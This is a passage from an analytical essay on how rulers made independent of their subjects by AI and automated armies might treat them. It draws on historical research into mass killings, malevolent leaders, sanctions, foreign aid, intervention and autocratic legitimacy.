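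No leader in either study was nearly as safe as a ruler with an automated army would be, and there are good reasons not to extend the results to such a ruler. In Young's account, a strong state restrains itself partly because people who trust it work in the formal economy and pay taxes. A ruler who lived on AI revenue would lose both his fear and that reason for restraint. Young's measure also covers every way of losing office, so a president who fears his generals counts as insecure even if his subjects pose no danger to him.

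The studies also barely cover violence unrelated to staying in office. Young mentions in a note that states sometimes use repression as a tool of policy, as in Stalin's collectivisation of Soviet farms and Hitler's "final solution", but he excludes these cases from his argument, though they are among the deadliest on record.

### Enemies who existed only in the ruler's mind

Leader Maynard cites estimates that between 80 million and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900. He finds that the killing was almost always far out of proportion to any challenge the perpetrators faced, and that many victims posed no obvious threat. He argues that the killers mostly thought they were defending their country or their regime against dangerous criminals, and rejects the view that they had abandoned practical concerns for a utopian dream.

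He calls mass killing "ideologically radicalised security politics". The leaders responsible believe, among other things, that a group of civilians is a threat, that its members are guilty of terrible crimes and that there is no alternative to killing them. Leaders without such beliefs almost always do something less extreme in a similar crisis. A ruler's ideology affects whom he fears, and he can stay afraid even when he is safe.

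Joseph Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals by the mid-1930s, but in 1937 and 1938 his police executed about 700,000 people as spies, saboteurs and enemies of the state. The victims included many of the Red Army's senior officers, whom the Soviet Union badly needed when Germany invaded a few years later. Democracies can also exaggerate threats, though usually with less terrible results. Davenport points out that American officials went to great lengths to suppress the Communist Party between the 1930s and the 1960s, although by most accounts its members did little that was dangerous. He adds that researchers don't know what governments perceive as a threat.

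AI could reassure a fearful ruler by showing him that no one was plotting, but it could also give him suspects. Suppose a system screens 10 million people for disloyalty, 1,000 of whom really are plotting, and wrongly flags one in every thousand loyal people. It would report about 10,000 innocent people along with the plotters. A ruler who felt safe could ignore the list, but one as fearful as Stalin might arrest everyone on it, and he would lose nothing by arresting innocent people if he no longer needed their work.

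### Jews whose labour the German war economy wanted

In 1942, Germany murdered hundreds of thousands of Jewish workers while it was trying to keep more Soviet prisoners of war alive for their labour.

Officials on the spot saw that killing Jews conflicted with Germany's need for their labour. In late 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled men in its arms workshops. The ministry replied that economic considerations should play no part. In September 1942 Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in occupied Poland, warned that removing Jewish workers at once would damage war production. By his count, about 300,000 of roughly a million workers were Jews, and 100,000 of those were skilled. He soon lost his post. Heinrich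 Himmler, the head of the SS, agreed to keep genuine armaments workers alive in camps for a time, but wrote that Hitler wanted them to disappear one day too.

The historian Ulrich Herbert argues in *Labour and Extermination* (1993) that economic interests affected the timing of the murders, but that ideology prevailed whenever the two could not be reconciled. Some Jews lived longer because they were useful. Those in the Łódź ghetto made uniforms for the German army, and the ghetto survived until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland. The SS then sent most of the roughly 70,000 people still there to Auschwitz.

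Himmler had his own reasons to keep prisoners alive. According to *SS, Economy, Labor*, a dissertation chapter, he found that the SS influenced the economy most through the large pool of labour it controlled. He wavered between the needs of his building projects and the pressure to exterminate Europe's Jews.

Other historians see more calculation in the killing. Food was scarce in 1942, and German officials in Poland argued that murdering Jews who did not work would leave more for everyone else. Germany also found replacements for the Jews who did work, and by 1944 it was using more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war. But calculation can't explain why officials chose Jews, or why they used scarce trains to bring families from Greece and the Netherlands to be killed in Poland.

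The Nazi leaders believed that Jews were a threat, although the Jews of occupied Europe had no army and no state. Hitler blamed Jews for Germany's defeat in 1918 and claimed that they controlled the governments of its enemies. In October 1943 Himmler told senior Nazis that he had ordered the killing of Jewish children as well as adults because the children would otherwise grow up to take revenge. The reviewer in Wilson Quarterly argues, against Valentino, that Jews threatened Germany's survival only in Hitler's fantasies, and draws on the sociologist Max Weber's observation that people can pursue an irrational aim by rational means.

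The murders eventually provoked some real resistance. Prisoners at the Treblinka and Sobibor death camps revolted in 1943 because they knew the SS would otherwise kill them. Himmler feared more revolts, and that November the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jews, most of them forced labourers, in and around Lublin in two days.

It is doubtful that Hitler would have spared anyone if he had felt more secure. Christopher Browning, a historian of the Holocaust, argues that Hitler moved towards killing all of Europe's Jews in the summer and autumn of 1941, when he thought he had almost won the war in the east. On this account, confidence made Hitler more dangerous because he felt free to do what he had long wanted. Christian Gerlach dates the decision to that December, after the United States had entered the war, which would suggest that fear played a larger part.

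### The T4 programme

In autumn 1939 Hitler signed a note allowing doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. The organisers called the killings "euthanasia" and ran them from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, so historians call the programme T4.

Asylums filled in a form for each patient, giving the diagnosis, the length of stay and the kind of work the patient could do. Three doctors marked the form, usually without meeting the patient, and a senior doctor made the final decision. Buses took the selected patients to one of six centres, where staff killed them with carbon monoxide. The organisers counted 70,273 people killed between January 1940 and August 1941.

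The reasoning was older than the Nazi regime. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a pamphlet in favour of killing people whose lives they considered worthless, and Hoche complained about the cost of caring for them. The Nazis added a theory of racial health, and their propaganda described patients in asylums as "useless eaters".

T4's staff took the economic argument seriously. They calculated that the killings would save 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, and worked out the savings in bread, meat and potatoes. Historians who analysed about 3,000 files of victims and survivors found that the ability to work was the most important factor in who lived. A patient who peeled potatoes for the asylum kitchen all day had a better chance than one who could do nothing. Jewish patients were an exception, since the organisers had them killed whether or not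 they could work.

The organisers killed these people because they thought caring for them was a waste. It is hard to find even an imagined threat here. The Nazis did claim that hereditary illness endangered the German race, and they sterilised about 400,000 people to stop them from having children. But even by that reasoning, someone who had been sterilised or locked in an asylum for life was no danger.

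In the extension of Esteban and colleagues' model, a ruler keeps people alive only if he would give up more for their sake than they cost him. The Nazis' T4 killings show how little some rulers would give up, since the expected saving was about 88 million Reichsmarks a year, roughly a thousandth of Germany's national income. A state made rich by AI could also support everyone for a small part of its income, but rulers who thought as the Nazis did would still begrudge the money, and they would consider far more people useless.

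Rumours spread as families received urns of ashes and implausible death certificates. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, no one would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home badly wounded. People copied the sermon and passed it around the country. Some officials wanted to hang him, but the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, feared that the regime would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war.

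Hitler stopped the gassing of asylum patients three weeks later. The sermon may not have been the only reason, since the organisers had just reached their target of about 70,000 deaths. But if it did matter, the patients got their reprieve because the government needed other people, the Catholic soldiers and families it depended on to fight the war.

The reprieve did not last. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less conspicuously, by starving them or giving them overdoses of sedatives. A separate programme for killing disabled children had never stopped. T4 doctors toured the concentration camps, picked out prisoners who were too ill to work, and sent thousands of them to the gas chambers. About a hundred of the staff later helped to run the death camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. By common estimates, the Nazis killed around 250,000 disabled people in all, so most of them died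 outside the programme that Galen had denounced. Public anger made the government hide the killing, but it gave disabled people little protection once the killing was hidden.

### The Khmer Rouge and the workers they needed

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 until Vietnam invaded less than four years later. By most estimates, between 1.5 million and 2 million of the country's about 8 million people died under its rule. The Khmer Rouge executed many of them, and others died of hunger, exhaustion or untreated disease.

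Few governments have depended more on manual labour. The leaders emptied the cities, abolished money and set out to make the country self-sufficient by growing rice. Their plan required 3 tonnes per hectare, about three times what Cambodian farmers had usually grown. They had almost no machinery, so former shopkeepers and students dug canals by hand. Yet local officials let workers starve and told them "to keep you is no gain; to lose you is no loss". The country also needed doctors, but of the several hundred who had worked there before 1975, only a few dozen were still alive and in Cambodia when their rule ended.

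Some of the Khmer Rouge's violence fits the instrumental account. It had just won a civil war, and began by killing the defeated government's officers and officials, some of whom might have fought back. The leaders also wanted to change how almost everyone lived, and expected people to resist. Valentino discusses Cambodia alongside the Soviet Union and China, where governments also used mass violence as they forced farmers into collectives.

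Before long, however, the leaders were mostly hunting enemies they had invented. At S-21, a prison in the capital, interrogators held at least 12,000 people, and only a handful are known to have survived. A large share of the prisoners were members of the Khmer Rouge. The interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to working for the American, Soviet or Vietnamese secret services and named supposed accomplices. The police then arrested those accomplices and tortured them into confessing to more imaginary plots.

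By 1978 the leaders suspected the whole population of the Eastern Zone, next to Vietnam, of having "Vietnamese minds", and killed at least 100,000 people there. The purge drove some of the zone's commanders to flee across the border and defect to Vietnam.

If machines had grown the rice and guarded the borders, fewer people would have died of overwork under the Khmer Rouge, and a safer leadership might have tortured fewer of its own members. But the leaders also wanted to get rid of the educated, the religious and the ethnic Vietnamese for ideological reasons. The leaders' need for these groups' labour had not stopped them, and without that need they would have had one less reason to leave anyone in the groups alive.

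### Rulers who are cruel by temperament

Some rulers seem to harm people without much strategy or doctrine. Francisco Macías Nguema, whom his nephew Teodoro Obiang later overthrew, won Equatorial Guinea's first presidential election in 1968. After an attempted coup the following year, he killed or imprisoned his main rivals, as many insecure rulers would have done. But he kept killing for a decade. He murdered most of his first cabinet and much of the small educated class, banned the word "intellectual" and closed the churches. According to widely repeated accounts, his guards once shot prisoners in a stadium while loudspeakers played the pop song "Those Were the Days".

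Of about 300,000 people, tens of thousands may have died and roughly a third fled. The cocoa plantations, which had made the country one of the richest in the region, fell into ruin. The violence deprived Macías of nearly everything a ruler could want from his subjects. He may have been mentally ill, and he certainly imagined plots, so we can't say how much of the violence came from cruelty and how much from fear. It also led to his overthrow. In 1979 he had several officers killed after they asked for their pay. One was a close relative of Obiang, a military commander, who overthrew him within weeks. A ruler with an army of machines wouldn't face a revolt of this kind, because machines don't ask to be paid and have no relatives to avenge.

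In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020) argue that people should worry much more about rulers like this. They describe malevolence as a set of four personality traits that tend to occur together: a readiness to manipulate others (Machiavellianism), an inflated sense of one's own importance (narcissism), a lack of empathy and remorse (psychopathy), and enjoyment of other people's pain (sadism). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had high levels of such traits. They accept that ideology, institutions and circumstances also matter, but argue that these men made things far worse than most other leaders would have in their place.

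Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are more likely than others to gain power, because they want it more and are willing to lie and kill for it. Once in power, such people do more harm, and advanced technology could make their rule permanent and extend it over far more victims. Althaus and Baumann therefore want psychologists to develop tests of malevolence that are hard to fake, and institutions to keep those who fail them away from power.

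The evidence for the first step is weak. By common estimates, about 1% of people are psychopaths. Babiak, Neumann and Hare put the figure at about 4% in a 2010 study of 203 managers, but these were managers whom American companies had picked out for promotion, not a random sample. Landay, Harms and Credé combined many studies in 2019 and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only very slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07.

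These studies mostly cover ordinary organisations, and nobody has given a personality test to a representative sample of dictators. Nai and Toros did ask experts to rate the personalities of election candidates around the world, and found that 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the rest. But the experts knew what these politicians had done, and may have inferred a nasty character from policies they disliked.

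Sadists seem to be rare among those who do the killing. Leader Maynard reports that organisations which carry out mass killings sometimes try hard to keep out psychopaths and sadists, because such people are difficult to control. Most people find it distressing to hurt others, and many soldiers struggle to fire at an enemy even in battle. Sadism in rulers is therefore probably responsible for a small part of state violence today, and their subordinates moderate it. Nobody screens a dictator for sadism before he takes power, and if machines carried out his orders, there would be no subordinates to moderate it.

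Even rare traits could matter a great deal over a long period. Suppose, for illustration, that one ruler in twenty is malevolent. The chance that a country has at least one malevolent ruler among twenty successive rulers is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only one ruler in a hundred is malevolent, the chance is still about 18%. In the past such rulers eventually died, lost a war or frightened their own officers into removing them, as Macías did. If one of them controlled an automated state, his rule might end only when he died, and he could choose an heir like himself.

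Unlike other independent rulers, one who enjoyed dominating people would still need his subjects, as victims or as an audience. He would therefore have a reason to stop them from leaving, which an indifferent ruler might allow.

### Which violence security would remove

Rulers with nothing to fear from their subjects would lose the motive for most episodes of state violence. Hoeffler found that most mass atrocities take place during civil wars. Most torture and political imprisonment is directed at people who oppose the government or might do so. A ruler who knew he could not lose a war or an uprising would have little reason to burn villages that fed guerrillas or to torture the leader of a strike, though he might still do so if their defiance insulted him.

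The share of deaths that security would prevent is much less certain. Nazi Germany murdered about 6 million Jews, Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of people in two years, and the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth or more of Cambodia's population. None of these regimes was fighting a serious revolt by the people it killed. A handful of such governments account for a large part of the twentieth century's victims, so the death toll could still be terrible even if there were far fewer episodes of mass killing.

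Security would end some violence and make other violence easier, but its effect on violence driven by imagined threats is less clear. Secure rulers might gradually relax, and successors who never had to fight for power might not share their suspicions. But a ruler can also stay afraid for life, even after the threat is gone. Stalin was still having doctors arrested for an invented plot in the last months of his life, after almost thirty years in power.

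A ruler who was both secure and independent of his subjects could more easily kill people he already hated or thought worthless. Goebbels worried about losing Westphalia, and generals worried about losing skilled workers. Such worries rarely prevented killings, but they delayed them or led killers to hide them, and the delay let some people survive. A ruler without such worries would have no reason to wait. He might attack fewer groups than rulers do now but go further against those he did attack. Ritter found a similar pattern among leaders who were merely secure in their jobs.

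## Foreign pressure and intervention

A ruler with nothing to fear from his own people may still have reason to fear other governments. American prisoners of war survived the German camps far more often than Soviet prisoners did, partly because the United States held Germans whom it could mistreat in return. Foreigners can criticise a cruel government, stop trading with it, feed its people or invade. Some of these measures work mainly because the ruler has to worry about his subjects' anger or lost output, so they would be much weaker against a ruler who could ignore his subjects.

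### Public criticism

Human rights groups often publicise a government's abuses, hoping that embarrassment or pressure from others will end them. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) studied what followed such "naming and shaming" in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. For each country and year, she counted how many of three kinds of critic had condemned the country: Amnesty International, two news magazines (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*) and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at state violence and political rights a year later.

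Governments rarely used less violence after criticism, and some used more. After each additional critic, torture rose by about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and disappearances rose by less. Political rights tended to improve, but in the main comparison the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and it became clearer only after three years.

Hafner-Burton suggests that a government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every prison guard. Some rulers also use violence to cancel out their own reforms. In Zimbabwe's 2008 election, supporters of President Robert Mugabe beat and tortured opposition members until their candidate withdrew.

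Two later studies found that criticism reduces killing. *International Organizations and Government Killing* (DeMeritt 2012) found that governments were less likely to kill civilians, and killed fewer, after human rights groups or the UN criticized them. Criticism was better at preventing killing than at limiting it once it had begun. *J'Accuse!* (Krain 2012) covered only genocides and political mass murders already under way between 1976 and 2008, and found that they became less severe after criticism.

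These results could all be true if governments respond to criticism by torturing opponents instead of killing them. But killings also rose after criticism in some of Hafner-Burton's tests, so this can't be the whole explanation. The effects of criticism are also hard to identify because critics focus most on countries where things are getting worse. *Human rights "Naming & Shaming" and civil war violence* (2012) concludes that yearly data cannot separate the possible mechanisms. A review of 23 reports in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* also found mixed results.

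The effect of foreign pressure seems to depend on who applies it. Research described in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* found that criticism by human rights organisations did not help by itself, but did when local groups or other governments joined in. According to an essay in Public Seminar, criticism from allies works better than criticism from rivals, which often provokes defiance, but allies are more reluctant to criticise.

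A ruler with an automated police force could no longer blame abuses on guards he didn't control, and if foreign criticism persuaded him, the abuses would stop at once. But foreigners would have fewer people to persuade. DeMeritt's theory assumes that a government has to delegate killing to individuals, who may worry about their reputations or a future trial. Replacing those individuals with machines would remove this restraint. A ruler with good surveillance could also silence the local groups that make foreign criticism more effective.

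Criticism can also lead other governments to act. *The impact of human rights INGO shaming on humanitarian interventions* studied non-Western countries from 1990 to 2005 and found that criticism by human rights groups made military intervention more likely. A ruler who doesn't care about his reputation might still respond to criticism if he feared it would lead to military intervention.

### Sanctions

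Foreign governments try to deter abuse with sanctions, which cut off trade, loans or aid. In a 2008 article, the political scientist Reed Wood found that governments became more repressive under sanctions between 1976 and 2001. He argues that sanctions weaken a leader's hold on power, so the leader uses more force to keep it. Dursun Peksen found the same for 1981 to 2000 in a 2009 article. Killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment became more common, even when the stated purpose of the sanctions was to improve human rights. Broad sanctions did more harm than limited ones, and sanctions imposed by many countries did more harm than those imposed by one.

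Governments often impose sanctions because a country is already getting worse, which could explain part of the pattern. But sanctions might also make things worse, because when imports stop, a ruler can give what is left to his army and let everyone else go without. Iraq's government responded to the UN embargo of 1990 by giving food rations to nearly the whole population, which made people more dependent on it.

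A 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health* by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot linked unilateral sanctions, those that a country or bloc imposes without the UN, to about 564,000 deaths a year (margin of error about 368,000 to 761,000). That is similar to the number of deaths from armed conflict. About half of the deaths linked to sanctions were of children under five. The study used death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. The researchers suggest that sanctions leave governments less money for health care and make food and medicine harder to import. They found no clear effect of UN sanctions.

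Researchers have tried several methods to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that led to them, but none can do this perfectly. Figures from inside a sanctioned country can also mislead. A 1999 survey suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of Iraq under sanctions. Later surveys found no such rise, and some researchers think Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 data.

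Sanctions have had better results where a government also depended on the people it oppressed. In 1985 American banks stopped renewing loans to South Africa, and the next year Congress restricted trade and investment. Apartheid ended within a decade, though historians disagree about how much sanctions contributed. The white government needed Black miners and factory workers, who were going on strike in growing numbers. If machines had done those jobs, almost all the pressure would have had to come from abroad.

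Sanctions on ordinary trade would do little to a ruler who relied on AI instead of his subjects and didn't mind if they became poorer. He would have no reason to fear a revolt, so he might not respond with the extra repression that Wood and Peksen found. But his subjects could still lose their food and medicine, and their suffering would put no pressure on him.

### Food aid and payments to rulers

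Food aid requires less of a ruler than other measures do. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects might tolerate them but still not pay to feed them. If foreigners pay for the food, he only has to let the lorries in. Aid should therefore save many people under an indifferent ruler, but few under one who wants them dead or gone.

Rulers can also use aid against the people it is meant for. During the Ethiopian famine of 1984 and 1985, the government used food to attract hungry people in the rebellious north to centres, then moved them south, often by force. It moved about 600,000 people, at least 50,000 of whom probably died. It expelled the French branch of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, for condemning the programme. Other governments have diverted food aid to their own supporters, as North Korea's did in the 1990s.

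Donors who discover that food aid is being stolen must either keep supplying the thieves or cut off people who need the food. In 2023 the American government and the UN's World Food Programme suspended food aid to Ethiopia for several months after finding large-scale diversion. American officials said that parts of the federal and regional governments were involved, which the federal government disputed. About 20 million people relied on food aid at the time. A ruler made rich by AI would have less need to steal grain to feed his soldiers, but he could still withhold it from a region he disliked.

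Foreigners could also pay an indifferent ruler to let people go. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany more than 3 billion marks to free about 33,000 political prisoners, which also gave East Germany a reason to arrest more people. A ruler with plenty of AI revenue wouldn't need the money, though he might let people leave without payment if he had no use for them. They would then need a country willing to take them in.

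Aid also depends on the donors. The United States had been providing about 40% of the humanitarian funding recorded by the UN. In January 2025 it froze nearly all its foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled 83% of the programmes of its aid agency, USAID. In Sudan, more than 1,100 communal kitchens closed within weeks of the freeze. An American network that warned of famines also went offline for months.

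A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected that cuts to American aid could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. It assumed that the programmes had saved as many lives as its statistical model estimated and that nobody would replace the money, so the real number could be much lower. The people who relied on the aid had no vote in American elections and supplied little that Americans needed. If a ruler neglected his subjects because he no longer needed them, most foreign governments would not need them either.

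### How mass killings end

African Arguments' *How Genocides End* (2008) criticises much of the writing on genocide for assuming that it ends either when foreign armies intervene or when the killers have finished. The political scientists Bridget Conley and Chad Hazlett studied all 43 campaigns of violence since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians. The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* summarises their results, which are bleak but show more varied endings than these two.

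In 16 of the 43 cases, the killers stopped because they had achieved their aims, often by eliminating a group they saw as a threat. In another 16, they kept power and the same aims but pursued them in other ways, for example because killing had become too expensive or more moderate leaders had gained influence. In the remaining 11, opponents at home or abroad defeated them. Armed foreign intervention was the main reason the killing ended in only four cases, and no neutral force ever ended killing on this scale.

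In recent decades, mass killings have ended more often because the perpetrators changed strategy, and less often because they completed their campaigns. Conley and Hazlett see this as an opportunity for foreigners to make killing more expensive and more politically damaging. But the World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* concludes that national politics determine when killing stops, and that foreign policy has at most a secondary influence. In Guatemala, according to Roddy Brett, the worst massacres of Maya villagers ended because the army had achieved its goals. International mediators helped bring about a final peace more than ten years later.

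A ruler with an automated army would be harder to stop in nearly all these ways. Rebels could hardly defeat him. He would lose fewer soldiers and no tax revenue by killing, so he would have fewer reasons to change his strategy. More campaigns might then continue until the ruler had achieved his aims. Past campaigns that ended this way lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 for the rest.

Arming the victims could also make things worse. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found that governments were more likely to commit mass killings when foreign states gave material aid to the people rising up against them. Foreign support can make an uprising look more dangerous, though the link may also arise because foreigners are more willing to help where the fighting is already worst. Foreign weapons might give a ruler who was safe from his unarmed subjects a reason to fear them again.

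*Ending Atrocity Crimes* (Bellamy, 2018) rejects the view that outsiders should let a winning government finish its war quickly, partly because governments that get away with atrocities may commit them again, and partly because other governments may follow their example. Some people hold that view because half-hearted intervention can prolong the killing, and Bellamy accepts that foreign responses are rarely timely and that self-interested ones can add to the deaths.

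### Three invasions that stopped mass killing

**East Pakistan, 1971.** Pakistan then consisted of two regions on either side of India. After a Bengali party from the eastern region won the national election, the army, dominated by West Pakistanis, began killing Bengali activists, students and Hindus in March. Estimates of the dead range from 300,000 to 3 million. About 10 million people fled to India, which trained and armed Bengali guerrillas. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, and India invaded. Pakistani forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

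**Cambodia, 1978–79.** Khmer Rouge soldiers repeatedly attacked villages in Vietnam, and in April 1978 they killed more than 3,000 people in one of them, Ba Chúc. Vietnam invaded in December and took the Cambodian capital within two weeks. China, an ally of the Khmer Rouge, attacked Vietnam in February 1979. The UN General Assembly let representatives of the deposed Khmer Rouge government keep Cambodia's seat, mainly because many countries refused to accept a government that Vietnam had installed.

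Idi Amin ruled Uganda as a dictator from 1971, and his forces may have killed as many as 300,000 people. In late 1978 his army occupied part of Tanzania. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, sent his army into Uganda together with Ugandan exiles, and they captured the capital in April 1979. The government that came to power the following year also killed a great many civilians while fighting rebels.

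The countries that intervened had strong reasons of their own. PBS's *Worse Than War*, an extract from a book by the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, points out that India had strategic reasons to fight Pakistan and that Vietnam was responding to attacks on its territory. Sympathy may have played some part, since Indian leaders spoke of rescuing the Bengalis and Nyerere had condemned Amin's murders for years. But Nyerere invaded Uganda only after Amin had attacked Tanzania.

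All three governments had harmed a neighbour as well as their own people. A ruler who killed people quietly, kept them from fleeing and left his neighbours alone would give foreign governments much less reason to invade.

Foreign governments are often unwilling to risk their soldiers where they have few interests at stake. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, and the United States soon withdrew. In April 1994, as the genocide of the Tutsi began in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. Tutsi-led rebels ended the genocide by winning the war. Governments with armies of machines would risk fewer of their own people's lives by intervening, so they might be more willing to help people in other countries. But they might also be more willing to start other wars, and the ruler they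 opposed could have machines too.

### The campaign against Leopold II

Criticism and diplomacy made King Leopold II of Belgium give up his private colony in the Congo without a war. The Congolese whom he forced to collect rubber had no vote, no newspapers and no army strong enough to remove him, so pressure to end his rule had to come mostly from outside the Congo.

Edmund Morel, a clerk for a Liverpool shipping company, noticed in the late 1890s that ships arrived in Antwerp full of Congolese rubber and ivory but returned carrying mostly guns, ammunition and supplies for Europeans. Since almost nothing went back to pay for the rubber, he concluded that people were being forced to collect it. He left his job and began to publish what he knew.

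In 1903 the House of Commons asked the British government to raise the matter with other powers. The government sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the Congo River to investigate, and published his report the next year. Casement and Morel then founded the Congo Reform Association, which held hundreds of public meetings. Alice Seeley Harris, a missionary, photographed people whose hands soldiers had cut off, and the campaign showed her pictures to audiences in Britain and the United States.

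Leopold paid journalists and lobbyists to defend him and appointed a commission of inquiry, apparently expecting it to clear him. In 1905 the commission confirmed most of the charges. Critics in the Belgian parliament used its findings, and in 1908 parliament voted to take over the colony. Belgium assumed the Congo's debts and promised Leopold another 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

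The campaign succeeded because Leopold depended on outsiders. He held the Congo only because other powers had recognised his claim in 1884 and 1885, after he promised free trade and better lives for Africans. He had also borrowed from the Belgian state, which had an option to annex the colony. Belgium, a small country, relied on Britain and others to protect its neutrality. Britain refused to recognise the annexation until 1913, which gave Belgium a reason to reform the colony. Foreign self-interest contributed here too, since Liverpool merchants whom Leopold had shut out of the Congo's trade helped pay for the campaign.

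Leopold was also giving up a smaller income than he had once earned, because the wild rubber was running out. Belgium stopped the worst abuses over the following years but continued to force people to work in mines and on plantations. Even so, many people in Europe and America gave time and money to help strangers who could do nothing for them in return. An independent ruler in his own country would be harder to remove, because no parliament elsewhere would be ready to take over the country.

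### What foreign governments could still withhold

A ruler who needed nothing from his subjects would probably still need things from abroad. He would lose money if foreign customers stopped buying his exports, and his data centres would need electricity, which in many countries comes from imported fuel. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell him fuel or parts for his power stations, although a ruler with his own gas and solar power would be harder to pressure.

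Advanced chips may offer more leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The American government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, mainly for military reasons. But in 2019 it restricted sales of American technology to 28 Chinese companies and government bodies, including the camera maker Hikvision, because of their part in the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Hikvision remained one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras.

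Export controls act slowly because the chips a ruler already owns keep working for years. A ruler who rents AI over the internet is more exposed, since the supplier can cut him off within hours, but this works only if other suppliers refuse him too. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped an Israeli military intelligence unit from using some of its cloud and AI services, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. The newspaper also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to use another company.

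Rivalry between powers makes foreign pressure less likely to work. When Western countries cut trade with Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, China and India bought much more Russian oil. If several countries sold powerful AI, each might protect cruel governments that bought from it, as Saudi Arabia protects Bahrain's king. But a ruler who relied on a single supplier would have to listen if that supplier asked him to stop mistreating his subjects.

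Nuclear weapons protect rulers from invasion. Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda had none when their neighbours invaded, and no foreign army has ever entered a nuclear-armed state to stop it from killing its own people. A nuclear-armed ruler who also no longer needed his subjects would have little to fear from them or from foreign armies. AI might eventually weaken this protection by helping an attacker find hidden missiles and submarines, but a ruler who feared losing his weapons might use them before that happened.

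### Rivalry and the cost of supporting people

Competition between states could harm people their rulers no longer need. In the era of mass armies, rivalry gave governments a reason to feed and educate future soldiers. Once machines do the fighting, school meals no longer help national defence, and the money could buy more machines. North Korea already spends a far larger share of its income on its military than most countries, while many of its people are undernourished.

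How badly a generous state would fall behind depends on whether the cost of supporting people grows with its economy. Suppose two rival states each start with an income of 100 units and reinvest everything they don't spend on their people. Each unit they reinvest adds 0.3 units to income in every later year. The first state spends nothing on its people, and the second spends 5 units a year. The second state's income next year is then

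*Y* + 0.3(*Y* − 5),

where *Y* is its income this year. After 20 years it will be about 5% poorer than its rival, and the gap will never become much larger, because 5 units soon become a trivial part of its income. If it instead spends 5% of its income every year, it will be 21% poorer after 20 years and 44% poorer after 50.

Competition would therefore put little pressure on a state that had to pay only for its subjects' basic needs, at a fixed cost. The pressure would be much greater if AI industries bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because necessities would become more expensive as the economy grew. Even a 5% disadvantage might worry a government that expected a war against an evenly matched rival.

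Rival states can also compete for admiration. In 1952 the American government urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation gave the Soviet Union useful propaganda. States that want allies or talented immigrants might treat their people better. However, AI would make foreign talent less valuable, and an ally's territory or chips might matter more than its people's opinion.

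One state might eventually become so powerful that no other could threaten it or refuse it anything it needed. Foreign criticism, sanctions and armies would then give its ruler no reason to treat people better. But he would also have no rival to keep up with, so he could feed everyone without making himself less safe.

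## Conscience, legitimacy and the duty to provide

A ruler with no rivals and no need of his subjects would easily have the means to treat them well, but he would have to want to. Many autocrats have fed the hungry or softened punishments even though nobody could vote them out. Their reasons varied, and only some of those reasons could still move a ruler who no longer depended on his people.

A king might open his granary in a bad winter for several reasons, and the villagers would get the same grain whatever the reason. He might be afraid of riots and think that grain is cheaper than more guards. He might have learned as a boy that a king feeds his people, and be ashamed not to. Or he might have ridden through a village that morning and felt sorry for the children.

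These motives lead to different behaviour once helping is no longer useful to the ruler or nobody can see it. A king who only wants approval gains as much from a false report that he fed people as from feeding them. A king with a sense of duty would send grain even if nobody found out. A king moved by pity would feed the village he had seen, but might not think of the one in the next valley.

### Why rulers want their subjects' approval

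Gerschewski (2013) argues in *The three pillars of stability* that autocracies last when they repress opponents, win over powerful people and gain support from everyone else, which he calls legitimation. People may support a government because it provides jobs, order and rising incomes, or because of what it stands for, such as a religion, a nation or an admired leader. In Mexico, one party kept voters' support for decades, largely because they remembered the years of growth. It lost the presidency in 2000, when younger voters who had not lived through those years turned against it.

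Approval is valuable to rulers because force is expensive, and Gerschewski thinks governments can't afford to stay in power for long through repression alone. In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he says that autocrats seek legitimacy to control the masses.

It is hard to measure how much approval matters, because people in a dictatorship hide their opinions, and a lack of protest may only mean that they are afraid. Lueders and Croissant tested the theory in 2014 and found that it explained little about which autocracies with competitive elections survived, though other researchers disputed how they had applied it.

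The theory also assumes that rulers need the people they rule. Gerschewski accepts that some past tyrants may have governed without much concern for their subjects' support, but argues that rulers and subjects now depend on each other too much for that. AI could end rulers' dependence on their subjects.

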